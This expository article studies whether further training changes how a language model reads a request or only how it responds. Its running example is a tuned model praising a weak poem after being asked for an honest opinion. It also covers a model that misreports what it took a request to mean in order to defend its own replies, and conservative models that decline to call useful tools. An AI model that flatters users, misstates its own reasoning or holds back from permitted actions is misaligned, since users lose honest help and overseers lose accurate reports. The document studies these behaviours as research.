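# Telling whether training changed a language model's understanding of instructions or only its responses

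## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Shorter stages of further training then produce a tuned model, which answers requests as an assistant would. This further training changes the model's answers a great deal. It may change what the model understands a request to mean, or only how the model responds. The answers can look the same in both cases, so researchers have turned to other evidence, such as the model's responses to reworded requests and the numbers inside the network.

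### One request, two explanations

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks for an honest opinion. The base model often criticises the poem for faults such as forced rhymes or a last stanza that repeats the first, but the tuned model mostly praises it. What did the further training do?

Two terms help here. The *reading* of a request is what the model takes it to ask for, in so far as this guides several kinds of output and not just one. The *response policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the model chooses an output given its reading. ("Takes" implies nothing about conscious understanding.) Write x for the request together with the poem, r for a possible reading and y for a reply. Then the chance of a given reply is

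P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · π(y | r, x)

where P(r | x) says how likely each reading is and π is the response policy. On the changed-reading hypothesis, training moved P(r | x). "Honest opinion" now mostly counts as a request for encouragement, and the tuned model responds to such requests just as the base model did, with praise. On the changed-policy hypothesis, P(r | x) stayed where it was. The request still counts as one for a frank assessment, and π now gives praise anyway. Both factors could of course move at once, and in a real training run they may well do so.

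The poem is an invented case, but it has close relatives in the literature. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short stories in which somebody asks for a verdict on a poem, a cake or a presentation. Each story states the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options. Murthy and colleagues then fitted a formula from research on human politeness, in which the probability of a remark u, given the true opinion s, follows

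P(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre])

The three U terms measure how well the remark conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects a chosen balance of candour and kindness. The ω terms are the weights on each, and α sets how strictly the choice of remark follows the weighted total. The weights describe something like a response policy. They changed fastest in the first quarter of preference training, and one widely used set of human preference data led to a higher social weight than a synthetic alternative did. These training runs started from models that already followed instructions, so they cannot show how often a base model criticises. In commercial models, a plain instruction to make someone feel good also lowered the weight on information, so a shift in the weights can come from a change in the request as well as from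 training.

It matters which hypothesis is true partly because they predict different behaviour in new situations. Suppose the user instead writes, "List the faults in this poem; I don't want encouragement." If training changed only how the model reads the phrase "honest opinion", the criticism should return, because the new request avoids that phrase. If training produced a general policy of praising writers to their faces, the model should keep praising or list only quibbles. Or suppose a teacher asks the tuned model whether a colleague's gushing reply gave a student the honest opinion she had asked for. The model would be more likely to say yes if its reading of the phrase had changed, whereas if only its policy had changed, it could say no even though it gushes when a student asks it directly. These predictions depend on how broad the change is. A policy could apply only to requests containing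 the phrase "honest opinion", and then the first comparison would tell us little.

The two changes also need different repairs. If training changed the model's reading of the phrase, developers need to teach it what users mean, through new training examples or a standing instruction that spells it out. That instruction wouldn't help if only the policy changed, because the model already reads the phrase correctly. Developers would instead have to change whatever in training favoured praise.

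The question also bears on honesty. Under the changed-reading hypothesis, the network misunderstands the user, whereas under the changed-policy hypothesis it registers a request for criticism and supplies something else. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, regards a gap between what a model represents and what it answers as a central concern for assessing the honesty of language models. Laubrock's distinction is related to the one between reading and policy but differs from it. It concerns properties of a text, such as whether an AI wrote it, and how the answer draws on the network's internal record of them, while a reading concerns the request itself.

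### From base model to tuned model

In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity that pretraining maximises as

L = Σ_i log P(u_i | u_{i−k}, …, u_{i−1}; Θ)

Here u_i is the i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens in view, and Θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Nothing in this formula rewards helpfulness. If a base model criticises the poem, it is probably because posts that share a poem and ask for honest opinions are often followed by criticism.

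Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict tokens, but on example dialogues in which an assistant carries out requests. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Some developers first train a separate reward model to imitate these judgments. Direct preference optimisation skips this step and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. If the judges like kind answers, preference training could make the model more likely to give praise.

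In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The scores may come from a reward model, which is why preference training is often a form of reinforcement learning, or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests a mathematical answer. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training starts from a base model and a constraint keeps the result close to it, so training in effect redistributes probability among outputs the base model could already produce. On this account, praise was already among the base model's possible replies. That does not favour either hypothesis, since training could make praise more likely by changing the model's reading or its policy.

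*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence of one open family of models, which gives some idea of the relative size of the stages. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by 100 billion tokens of material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then by a stage on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

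The team also released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from the end of every stage, so a researcher can find the stage at which praise takes over. However, the developers of Olmo 3 deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the middle stage, before the base model was finished. Comparing such a base model with its tuned descendant therefore compares two networks that have both been trained on instruction data.

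### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer computes an updated vector for every position in the text. These vectors are the *activations*. Through a mechanism called attention, the vector at one position can draw on those at earlier positions, and never on later ones. In the standard formula,

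Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

each position contributes a query, a key and a value (the rows of Q, K and V). The match between a position's query and another position's key sets how much of the other's value flows in. The softmax turns the matches into shares that sum to one, and d_k, the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token.

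When the model writes a reply, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the *KV cache* and reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing the whole conversation. The user's words therefore influence the reply only through what the network computed at their positions and later ones. If the poem comes before the request, the activations over the poem cannot depend on the request, so any interpretation of the request must be computed at the request's own tokens or later.

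Loos and Eberle (2026) point out in *KV-Cache Patching* that a trained change could therefore arise either in the processing of the earlier tokens or in the computation that selects each token of the answer. These two places don't necessarily correspond to the model's reading of the prompt and its response policy. For example, the activations at the end of the prompt could already hold a tendency to praise, which would be policy even though it is stored in the cache before the reply begins.

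Researchers can compare the two models part by part. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps its design, so layer 12 of the tuned model can be compared with layer 12 of the base model on the same token of the same prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews earlier findings that tuned models' weights stay very close to the originals, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities already present. Comparing the models systematically is called model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one form, in which researchers train a tool on the difference between the two models' activations to break it into separate features.

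Small differences in weights can have large effects on behaviour, and it can be hard to tell whether tuning produced a given feature of the tuned model. Still, experimenters have far more access to these networks than psychologists have to their subjects' minds. As Laubrock observes, an experimenter can record, replace and restore every state of such a network, and can feed the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the upper layers of another.

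### Competence and performance

The idea that behaviour may misrepresent what lies behind it is much older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it. Performance directly reflects competence only in an idealised speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and slips. For example, English grammar permits the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", but it is hard to follow without pencil and paper. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to limited memory, not to a gap in the hearer's grasp of relative clauses. Linguists have to infer the underlying rules from imperfect behaviour. They can't just ask speakers for the rules, because speakers' reports about their own knowledge may be wrong. A model's report may also be wrong when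 a test asks it what it took a request to mean.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) extended to machines the distinction between what a system knows and what it does. Much of its argument rests on studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they stare measurably longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air. They know that unsupported objects fall, and their clumsy hands had hidden this knowledge. Researchers also taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language, so that a vocal tract unsuited to speech would not matter. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so in this case the apparent difference from human children was real. In both cases, researchers removed an obstacle that could hide knowledge and looked again. For the poem, that would mean finding a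 situation in which nothing favours praise and seeing whether the criticism comes back.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a neural network. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions". They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting that success shows competence but accepting that failure shows a lack of it. A failure may be due to an *auxiliary factor*, which interferes with the competence being tested but isn't part of it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

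One is a task demand, an extra requirement that the test itself imposes. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Asking a model about grammar can also impose a task demand, since the model may answer wrongly even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Task demands are especially likely to affect base models. A base model that answers the request for an opinion with a second poem may have failed only because of the format.

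Another is a limit on computation at the time of answering. A transformer that must reply at once cannot solve many problems that take several dependent steps, but it often can when the prompt lets it write out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this limit with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. The test sentence is about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The same model favours "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

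The remaining kind is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network formed a general procedure, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Of the three kinds, this comes closest to the changed-policy hypothesis, in which whatever produces criticism of poems would still be intact but a trained tendency to praise would override it.

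### Where the analogy is inexact

It is tempting to equate the reading with competence and the response policy with performance. The fit is loose, for several reasons.

Performance errors can be systematic, though people often describe them as noise around a fixed competence. Chomsky allows for errors "random or characteristic" and describes regular effects. Nesting makes sentences harder, and nesting a clause inside another of its own type seems to make them harder still. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that generative linguists deny that performance merely adds noise. Performance errors differ from a response policy in their origin, because memory limits and slips keep speakers from doing what their grammar allows, whereas training selected the response policy. If training rewarded praise, a tuned model that praises a weak poem succeeds by the standard that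 shaped it, unlike a tired reader who fails at a long sentence. The praise may even take skill, such as finding the one good line and dwelling on it. A response policy can thus have a competence of its own, and can be carried out well or badly.

This makes the phrase "ideal conditions" hard to apply to the tuned model. A struggling reader understands the nested clause when given more time, but with more computation the tuned model might criticize the poem or might just praise it more skillfully. Whether the model is competent has no answer until someone specifies the standard, and assessing a poem frankly is a different standard from pleasing its author.

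A reading is what a request counts as on a particular occasion, not a capacity. The tuned model could be able to tell requests for criticism from requests for comfort and still treat this request as one for comfort. Training would then have changed the reading but not the capacity. Showing that the tuned model *can* recognise a request for criticism therefore does not by itself refute the changed-reading hypothesis. One would need to show that it recognised this request as one for criticism, with this poem and this wording.

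Some would reject the comparison because, in their view, a language model's behaviour is its competence. Millière leaves open whether the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models, but suggests two possible closer counterparts to the linguists' version. In one, a network misrepresents a feature of a sentence, and experimenters establish the error by altering the network's activations. In the other, several circuits compete to determine the network's output. Both may show that a model has a capacity its behaviour does not always reflect, and researchers have to examine the inside of the network to find either.

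## Why the same behaviour fits both explanations

Counting how often the model praises poems before and after training does not show whether training changed its reading of the request or only its response policy, because a suitable change in either would produce the same counts.

### The poem in numbers

With q(r | x) for the chance of each reading, the formula from the first section is

p(y | x) = Σ_r q(r | x) · π(y | r, x)

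where π is still the response policy. Suppose the request has only two possible readings, critique and encouragement, and the base model reads it as a request for encouragement with probability 0.2. The model gives praise with probability 0.2 under the critique reading and 0.9 under the encouragement reading. Its overall chance of praising the poem is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

After further training, the model praises the poem 76% of the time. Perhaps its policy stayed the same and q(encouragement) rose from 0.2 to 0.8:

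0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

Or perhaps q stayed the same and the chance of praise under the critique reading rose from 0.2 to 0.725:

0.8 × 0.725 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.76

Intermediate cases also fit. If q(encouragement) rose to 0.5 and the chance of praise under the critique reading rose to 0.62, the total is again 0.76. We can estimate only this total from the replies, but it depends on three unknown quantities (q and the two chances of praise). Collecting more replies would make the estimate more precise without separating the three quantities.

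The wording of the replies is only weak evidence for which explanation is right. Suppose the base model nearly always ended its encouraging replies with "keep writing", and the tuned model's praise ends the same way. This similarity suggests that the model is still using its old policy for encouragement and that its reading of the instructions has changed. But training that rewarded praise would probably have strengthened the kind of praise the model already produced, including the stock ending.

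*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports an example of this problem. Training a model to answer in a particular style also changed its results on a test of bias, although the training had not targeted bias. Nearly all of the change that a user would notice came from the model answering ambiguous questions more often. Control models trained on the same prompts with unmodified answers moved in the opposite direction, so the form of the training answers mattered. But the researchers acknowledge that their design could not determine whether the preferences behind the model's answers had changed.

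### Asking a second question

Why not ask the model which the user wanted, critique or encouragement? Suppose the base model's answer to this question matches its reading 95% of the time. It then answers "encouragement" with probability

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

This figure rises to 0.77 if training raised q(encouragement) to 0.8 and changed nothing else, but stays at 0.23 if training changed only the policy for replying to poets. For praise, the two hypotheses made the same prediction.

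But the model also needs a policy for answering the second question, and training may have changed that policy as well. Suppose training favoured answers that make the model's own conduct look appropriate. Under the critique reading, the model might now answer "encouragement" with probability 0.725 instead of 0.05. The total is then

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.77

which is what a changed reading predicts, although q has not moved. The opposite error is possible too. If q(encouragement) did rise to 0.8 but training also taught the model to answer "critique" whenever a user writes "honest", the figure could stay at 0.23.

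The second question therefore separates the hypotheses only if training did not change the model's policy for that question, meaning how it turns its reading into an answer. Each extra question adds one measurement but also at least one such unknown policy. The assumption that training left the policy unchanged is more plausible for some questions than for others. A model that has just praised a poem may have been trained to defend its replies, so asking it to justify itself is risky. It is less obvious why training on poems would affect how the model sorts strangers' requests into categories.

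### Why simplicity does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. The paper models a person as having a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine is given a complete description of the person's behaviour and has to recover R.

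Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts does not rule out such a planner, even though most people would find it absurd. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. Saying that the person wants nothing and simply does these things adds almost nothing to that program, and neither does saying that the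 person wants to do exactly these things and plans perfectly. A sensible account, with recognisable goals and a list of human biases, will probably be longer.

Simplicity cannot even settle whether a goal is positive or negative. Someone who seeks pain and always chooses the worst means to it behaves like someone who avoids pain competently. If we define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs. These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since one could design a language specifically so that the sensible account is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results hold for reasonable languages, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

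Both constructions have counterparts in the poem example, although a reading is not a reward function. If the response policy ignores the reading and praises with probability 0.76 under either one, any value of q fits. The counterpart of the reversed goal swaps the two readings in the changed-reading account, where the tuned model reads the request as one for encouragement 80% of the time. After the swap, the model reads the request as one for critique 80% of the time, and praises with probability 0.9 under the critique reading and 0.2 under the encouragement reading. The total probability of praise is still 0.76. This swapped account is fairly close to the changed-policy hypothesis, even though it looks perverse, because under both the model usually reads the request as one for critique and usually praises anyway.

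Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour. They suggest that people must share some such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A researcher who compares a base model with its tuned version needs assumptions too. Suppose twenty different kinds of output all shift as they would if the model's reading of its instructions had changed. One change of reading seems a better explanation than twenty separate changes of policy, but simplicity alone does not justify preferring it, since the simplest description of the outputs may not mention readings at all. The researcher also has to assume that the model has readings that guide several outputs, and that training left most of the other policies unchanged.

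### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, offers a different way to divide up behaviour. In a typical experiment, an observer sits in a dark room and reports whether a faint light appeared. The theory assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, on average more when there was a light, and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The experimenter records the hit rate H, the share of trials with a light that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of trials without a light that get a "yes". Two measures follow:

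d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a position on a bell curve; for example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.841) = 1. The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well the observer separates the two kinds of trial. The *criterion* c measures how much evidence the observer needs before answering "yes", and a negative c means the observer is inclined to answer "yes".

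In the poem example, a request from someone who wants encouragement is the signal, and praise is the "yes" response. If the base model praises 84.1% of the people who want encouragement and 15.9% of those who want criticism, then z(H) = 1 and z(FA) = −1, so d′ = 2 and c = 0. If training raises those rates to 97.7% and 50%, then z(H) = 2 and z(FA) = 0, so d′ is still 2 but c is now −1. The tuned model separates the two groups as well as before but praises both more readily. With equal numbers in the two groups, the share of appropriate replies still falls from 84% to 74%. Someone who saw only that fall might conclude that the model had become worse at telling the groups apart.

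Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give a real example from a benchmark that tests when a model should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. A sensible repair would make gemma-2-9b call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini call it less often.

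### When all the evidence shifts

We cannot treat d′ as a measure of the reading and c as a measure of the response policy. Many psychologists assumed that d′ measures perception and c measures decision, and *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is wrong.

The evidence in the poem example can be pictured as two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for people who want criticism is centred at −1, the curve for people who want encouragement is centred at +1, and the model praises whenever the evidence is above 0. Lowering the threshold to −1 produces the tuned model's praise rates of 50% and 97.7% respectively, but so does leaving the threshold at 0 and moving both curves up by 1. The value of c is the same in both cases because it depends on where the threshold lies relative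 to the midpoint between the curves. If the curves moved, the model now reads every request as more like a request for encouragement, and that change in reading shows up entirely in c.

Witt and colleagues demonstrated this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines, either 5 or 7 cm long, as "short" or "long". The observers perceived lines with outward tails as 13% longer and lines with inward tails as 13% shorter, while their threshold stayed at 6 cm. The simulated illusion therefore affected only perception, yet it changed c and did not change d′. When the researchers simulated a moving threshold instead, they got similar values of c and d′.

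The inference is safer when a manipulation can affect only one of the curves. For example, an illusion about lights cannot affect trials that have no light. Witt and colleagues argue that in such an experiment a perceptual effect will appear in d′, and c will reflect only decisions. The claim about c is not quite right with c as defined above, because moving one curve also moves the midpoint.

| What changes | H | FA | d′ | c |
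|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold falls by 1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 2 | −1 |
| Both curves rise by 1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 2 | −1 |
| Only the signal curve rises by 1 | 0.977 | 0.159 | 3 | −0.5 |

The false-alarm rate is the better guide in that kind of experiment because it changes only if the threshold changes. A researcher could run a similar test with poems by including prompts that contain a poem but no request. If training changed only how the model reads the words "honest opinion", praise should become more common only in responses to prompts that contain those words. If praise also becomes more common when the prompt contains no request, a general policy of praising is a likelier explanation. However, the tuned model may instead have learned to read any pasted poem as a request for encouragement.

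In studies of people, asking for a second kind of report has helped separate the two explanations. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people lines and asked them either to judge whether each line was shorter or longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. People learned which task to do only after the line disappeared. In different blocks, the lines had Müller-Lyer arrowheads, one length was more common, or one kind of mistake carried a larger penalty. All three manipulations shifted the criterion in the judgments, with effect sizes of 0.67, 0.79 and 1.08 standard deviations respectively. Only the illusion changed the reproduced lengths, with an effect size of 1.29, compared with 0.15 for the more common length and −0.12 for the penalty. This suggests that the illusion changed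 what people saw, while the other two manipulations changed only their answers.

The second report can also go wrong, as the arithmetic on the second question suggests. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which 505 people looked for a very faint striped patch that was sometimes absent. On some trials people reported whether a patch was there, and on others they adjusted a second patch to match what they had seen. This time, making patches more common or penalising misses also raised the average contrast that people reproduced. The researchers traced this to how often people set the contrast to zero, which amounted to answering "absent". When they removed the yes-or-no task, the effect on reproductions disappeared. Participants had carried habits from one task into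 the other, even though nobody had trained them to make their answers on the two tasks agree.

*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) suggests another remedy, measuring the internal state directly. Recordings from neurons have shown real sensory shifts in some experiments where behaviour fitted either explanation. Researchers can also measure a language model's internal activity, but they still have to establish what that activity represents.

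### Attempts to move the criterion alone

If signal detection theory describes language models, changes that affect only response bias should move c and leave d′ unchanged. Laubrock tested this with six open base models and their tuned versions, asking them to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored each text by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human" as its next word, and calculated d′ from how well these scores ranked AI texts above human ones. A d′ calculated this way doesn't depend on the threshold.

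Laubrock tried to shift the bias by adding a sentence stating that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text. Across all 72, the criterion changed by 1.19 on average. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and reliably in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough for a clean test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in three. So the theory holds approximately, and a small change in sensitivity after a change of prompt means little.

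The stated share also had a much larger effect on the tuned models. If the share goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer who trusts the sentence stating it should shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six tuned models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the ideal. Part of the difference is because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general. The rest could be because training changed how much weight the model gives the sentence, or because it changed what the model takes the sentence to be for, such as a hint about the answer the user wants, and the criterion measurements are consistent with both explanations.

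Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tried a different control, the *temperature*. A program divides a model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high temperature spreads it out. Temperature doesn't change the raw scores, so one might expect it to affect only the criterion. Cacioli had three models answer 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli counted correct answers as signal and incorrect ones as noise, and used the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer as the evidence.

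Raising the temperature increased both c and sensitivity. Between the lowest and highest settings, c on the trivia questions rose from −2.85 to −2.07 and from −2.88 to −2.56 in the two instruction-tuned models, and from −2.51 to −1.43 in the base model. Sensitivity was measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It rose by 0.071 to 0.146 across the models and question sets, and Cacioli had decided in advance to count changes of up to 0.016 as no change. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one fell from 59.2% to 33.6% correct over the same range. Temperature changes which answer the model gives, whereas an observer who becomes more cautious about reporting a light doesn't change whether the light was there.

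Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The formulas for d′ and c above assume equal spreads and are misleading when the spreads differ. Suppose the noise curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal curve has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, which is roughly the imbalance in Cacioli's instruction-tuned models. With the threshold at 1, H is 0.691 and FA is 0.159, so d′ = 1.5. With the threshold at 0, H is 0.841 and FA is 0.5, so d′ = 1.0. Moving only the threshold makes sensitivity appear to fall by a third. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring how well graded scores rank the cases, as Laubrock did.

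Instructions to be bold or cautious don't isolate response bias any better than temperature does. When Cacioli told two instruction-tuned models to be conservative, c moved by at most 0.11 while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the models refused 8% to 11% of the questions. For refusals, however, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reported a larger effect on bias than on sensitivity. It counted unsafe requests as signals and refusals as "yes" responses. Witt and colleagues' point applies here, since a system prompt that makes every request look more dangerous has the same effect on c as one that lowers the threshold for refusing.

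### What a measured criterion contains

An ordinary benchmark labels each case "yes" or "no", so the criterion depends on how clear-cut its cases happen to be. Dong and colleagues built a test with a fixed scale to avoid this. Each of its 1,880 questions is about whether using a tool would be wise in a given physical situation. For example, one question is about using a humidifier in a very dry room, and another is about using it in a dangerously wet room, so a model has to consider the state of the room as well as what humidifiers do.

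A rule supplies the answers. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as the goal, and a tool moves it by a step s. The evidence in favour of using the tool is

ΔU = |v| − |v + s|

which measures how much closer to the goal the tool brings the room. "Yes" is correct when ΔU is above zero. Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's rate of "yes" answers with

P(yes | ΔU) = σ(a · (ΔU − τ))

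where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope a plays the part of sensitivity, and τ, the point where the curve crosses one half, plays the part of the criterion. A positive τ means that the model says "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

They tested 44 open models. Of the 21 whose criterion they could determine well with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 18 were conservative. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 despite having the same number of weights, so size alone did not determine whether a model was conservative. The fitted curve is smoother than the models' actual behaviour, since they responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly at all to how much. Nine of the 21 did not reach a "yes" rate of one half at any level of evidence, so their τ is the point where the fitted curve crosses one half, even though their measured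 rates never do.

Some of this apparent caution was a preference for answering "no". Dong and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours acting. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for answering "no", the usual wording measures τ_d + b and the reversed wording measures τ_d − b, so averaging the two gives τ_d. The preference for "no" accounted for almost all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested this way, while the other 12 were still conservative after it was removed.

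Separating out the preference for a word helps, because that preference clearly belongs to the response policy, but what remains in τ_d is still ambiguous. The rule sets how useful a tool is in the test, but the model may still misjudge that usefulness. Suppose it takes every tool to be slightly less useful than it is. It will be less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether using the tool is wise, and more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether using it is a mistake. A cautious threshold would produce the same pattern.

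Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion deliberately. They steered five models by adding a chosen vector to the activations while each model was running. In Mistral-Small-24B, this raised the tool-calling rate on a separate benchmark from 37% to 55% and moved c from +0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In Qwen3-8B, τ went from +2.33 to −2.11 while the slope rose only from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four showed a significant change in sensitivity, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change in two of them. This is slightly less surprising given that the researchers had selected steering strengths that kept sensitivity near its original value. The result still shows that training can change a model's readiness to act while leaving its ability to separate the cases largely intact, but it does not establish whether ordinary training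 does this.

### What further training moves

Ordinary training often changes sensitivity as well. When Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on the correct answers instead, the slope rose by about 0.5 to 1.2 and the criterion moved close to zero. In Laubrock's comparison of base and tuned models, sensitivity to AI authorship was lower after training in 14 of 18 comparisons on identical prompts, by 0.34 on average. Some values were negative. The tuned Qwen3-8B, for instance, had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper segments, so it tended to treat the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Neither a moved threshold nor a uniform shift in how AI-like the texts seem can produce this, because both leave the order of the texts unchanged.

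The direction of the change depends on the task. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the first stage of tuning raised one model's d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 and another's from −0.88 to the highest value the test could measure.

A change in d′ does not show what caused it either. The "misread" in Laubrock's title refers to how models read out their internal information, but d′ could also fall because a model misread the request. When judging the chat messages, most of the tuned models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI authorship, although the AI messages in that set were more verbal than the human ones. A model that thought the question was about formality would give similar answers. Laubrock had to look inside the networks to argue that the problem was in the readout.

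Cacioli's comparison of a base model with an instruction-tuned one comes closest to the question about the poem. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B and its tuned version differed by only 0.055 in sensitivity and by 0.48 in criterion. Cacioli considered this consistent with instruction tuning mainly changing the response policy. However, the analysis was exploratory and covered one pair of models, and the similarity in sensitivity depends on the measure and the temperature. The AUC, calculated from the same trials, was 0.836 for the base model and 0.773 for the tuned one, a gap about four times the change that Cacioli had decided to treat as negligible. At the lowest temperature, the main measure of sensitivity differed by 0.40, with the tuned model scoring higher.

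The shift in criterion also fits the other interpretation. The models in these trials only answered questions, and Cacioli placed the cut-offs on the scale of answer probabilities afterwards. If instruction tuning made the model assign higher probabilities to all its answers, the curves for right and wrong answers would both have moved up past the fixed cut-offs.

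## Tests that change the instruction

A model that understands an instruction should behave differently when the instruction's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Researchers can test this easily by varying the instruction, keeping the material it applies to fixed, and comparing the answers.

In the poem example, both hypotheses gave the same 76% rate of praise when the user asked for an "honest opinion". With the same numbers, other requests should separate the two:

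| Request | Base model | Tuned, if the reading changed | Tuned, if the policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is your honest opinion?" | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| "Give me a frank assessment." | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| "List the poem's faults." | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| "Say something encouraging." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

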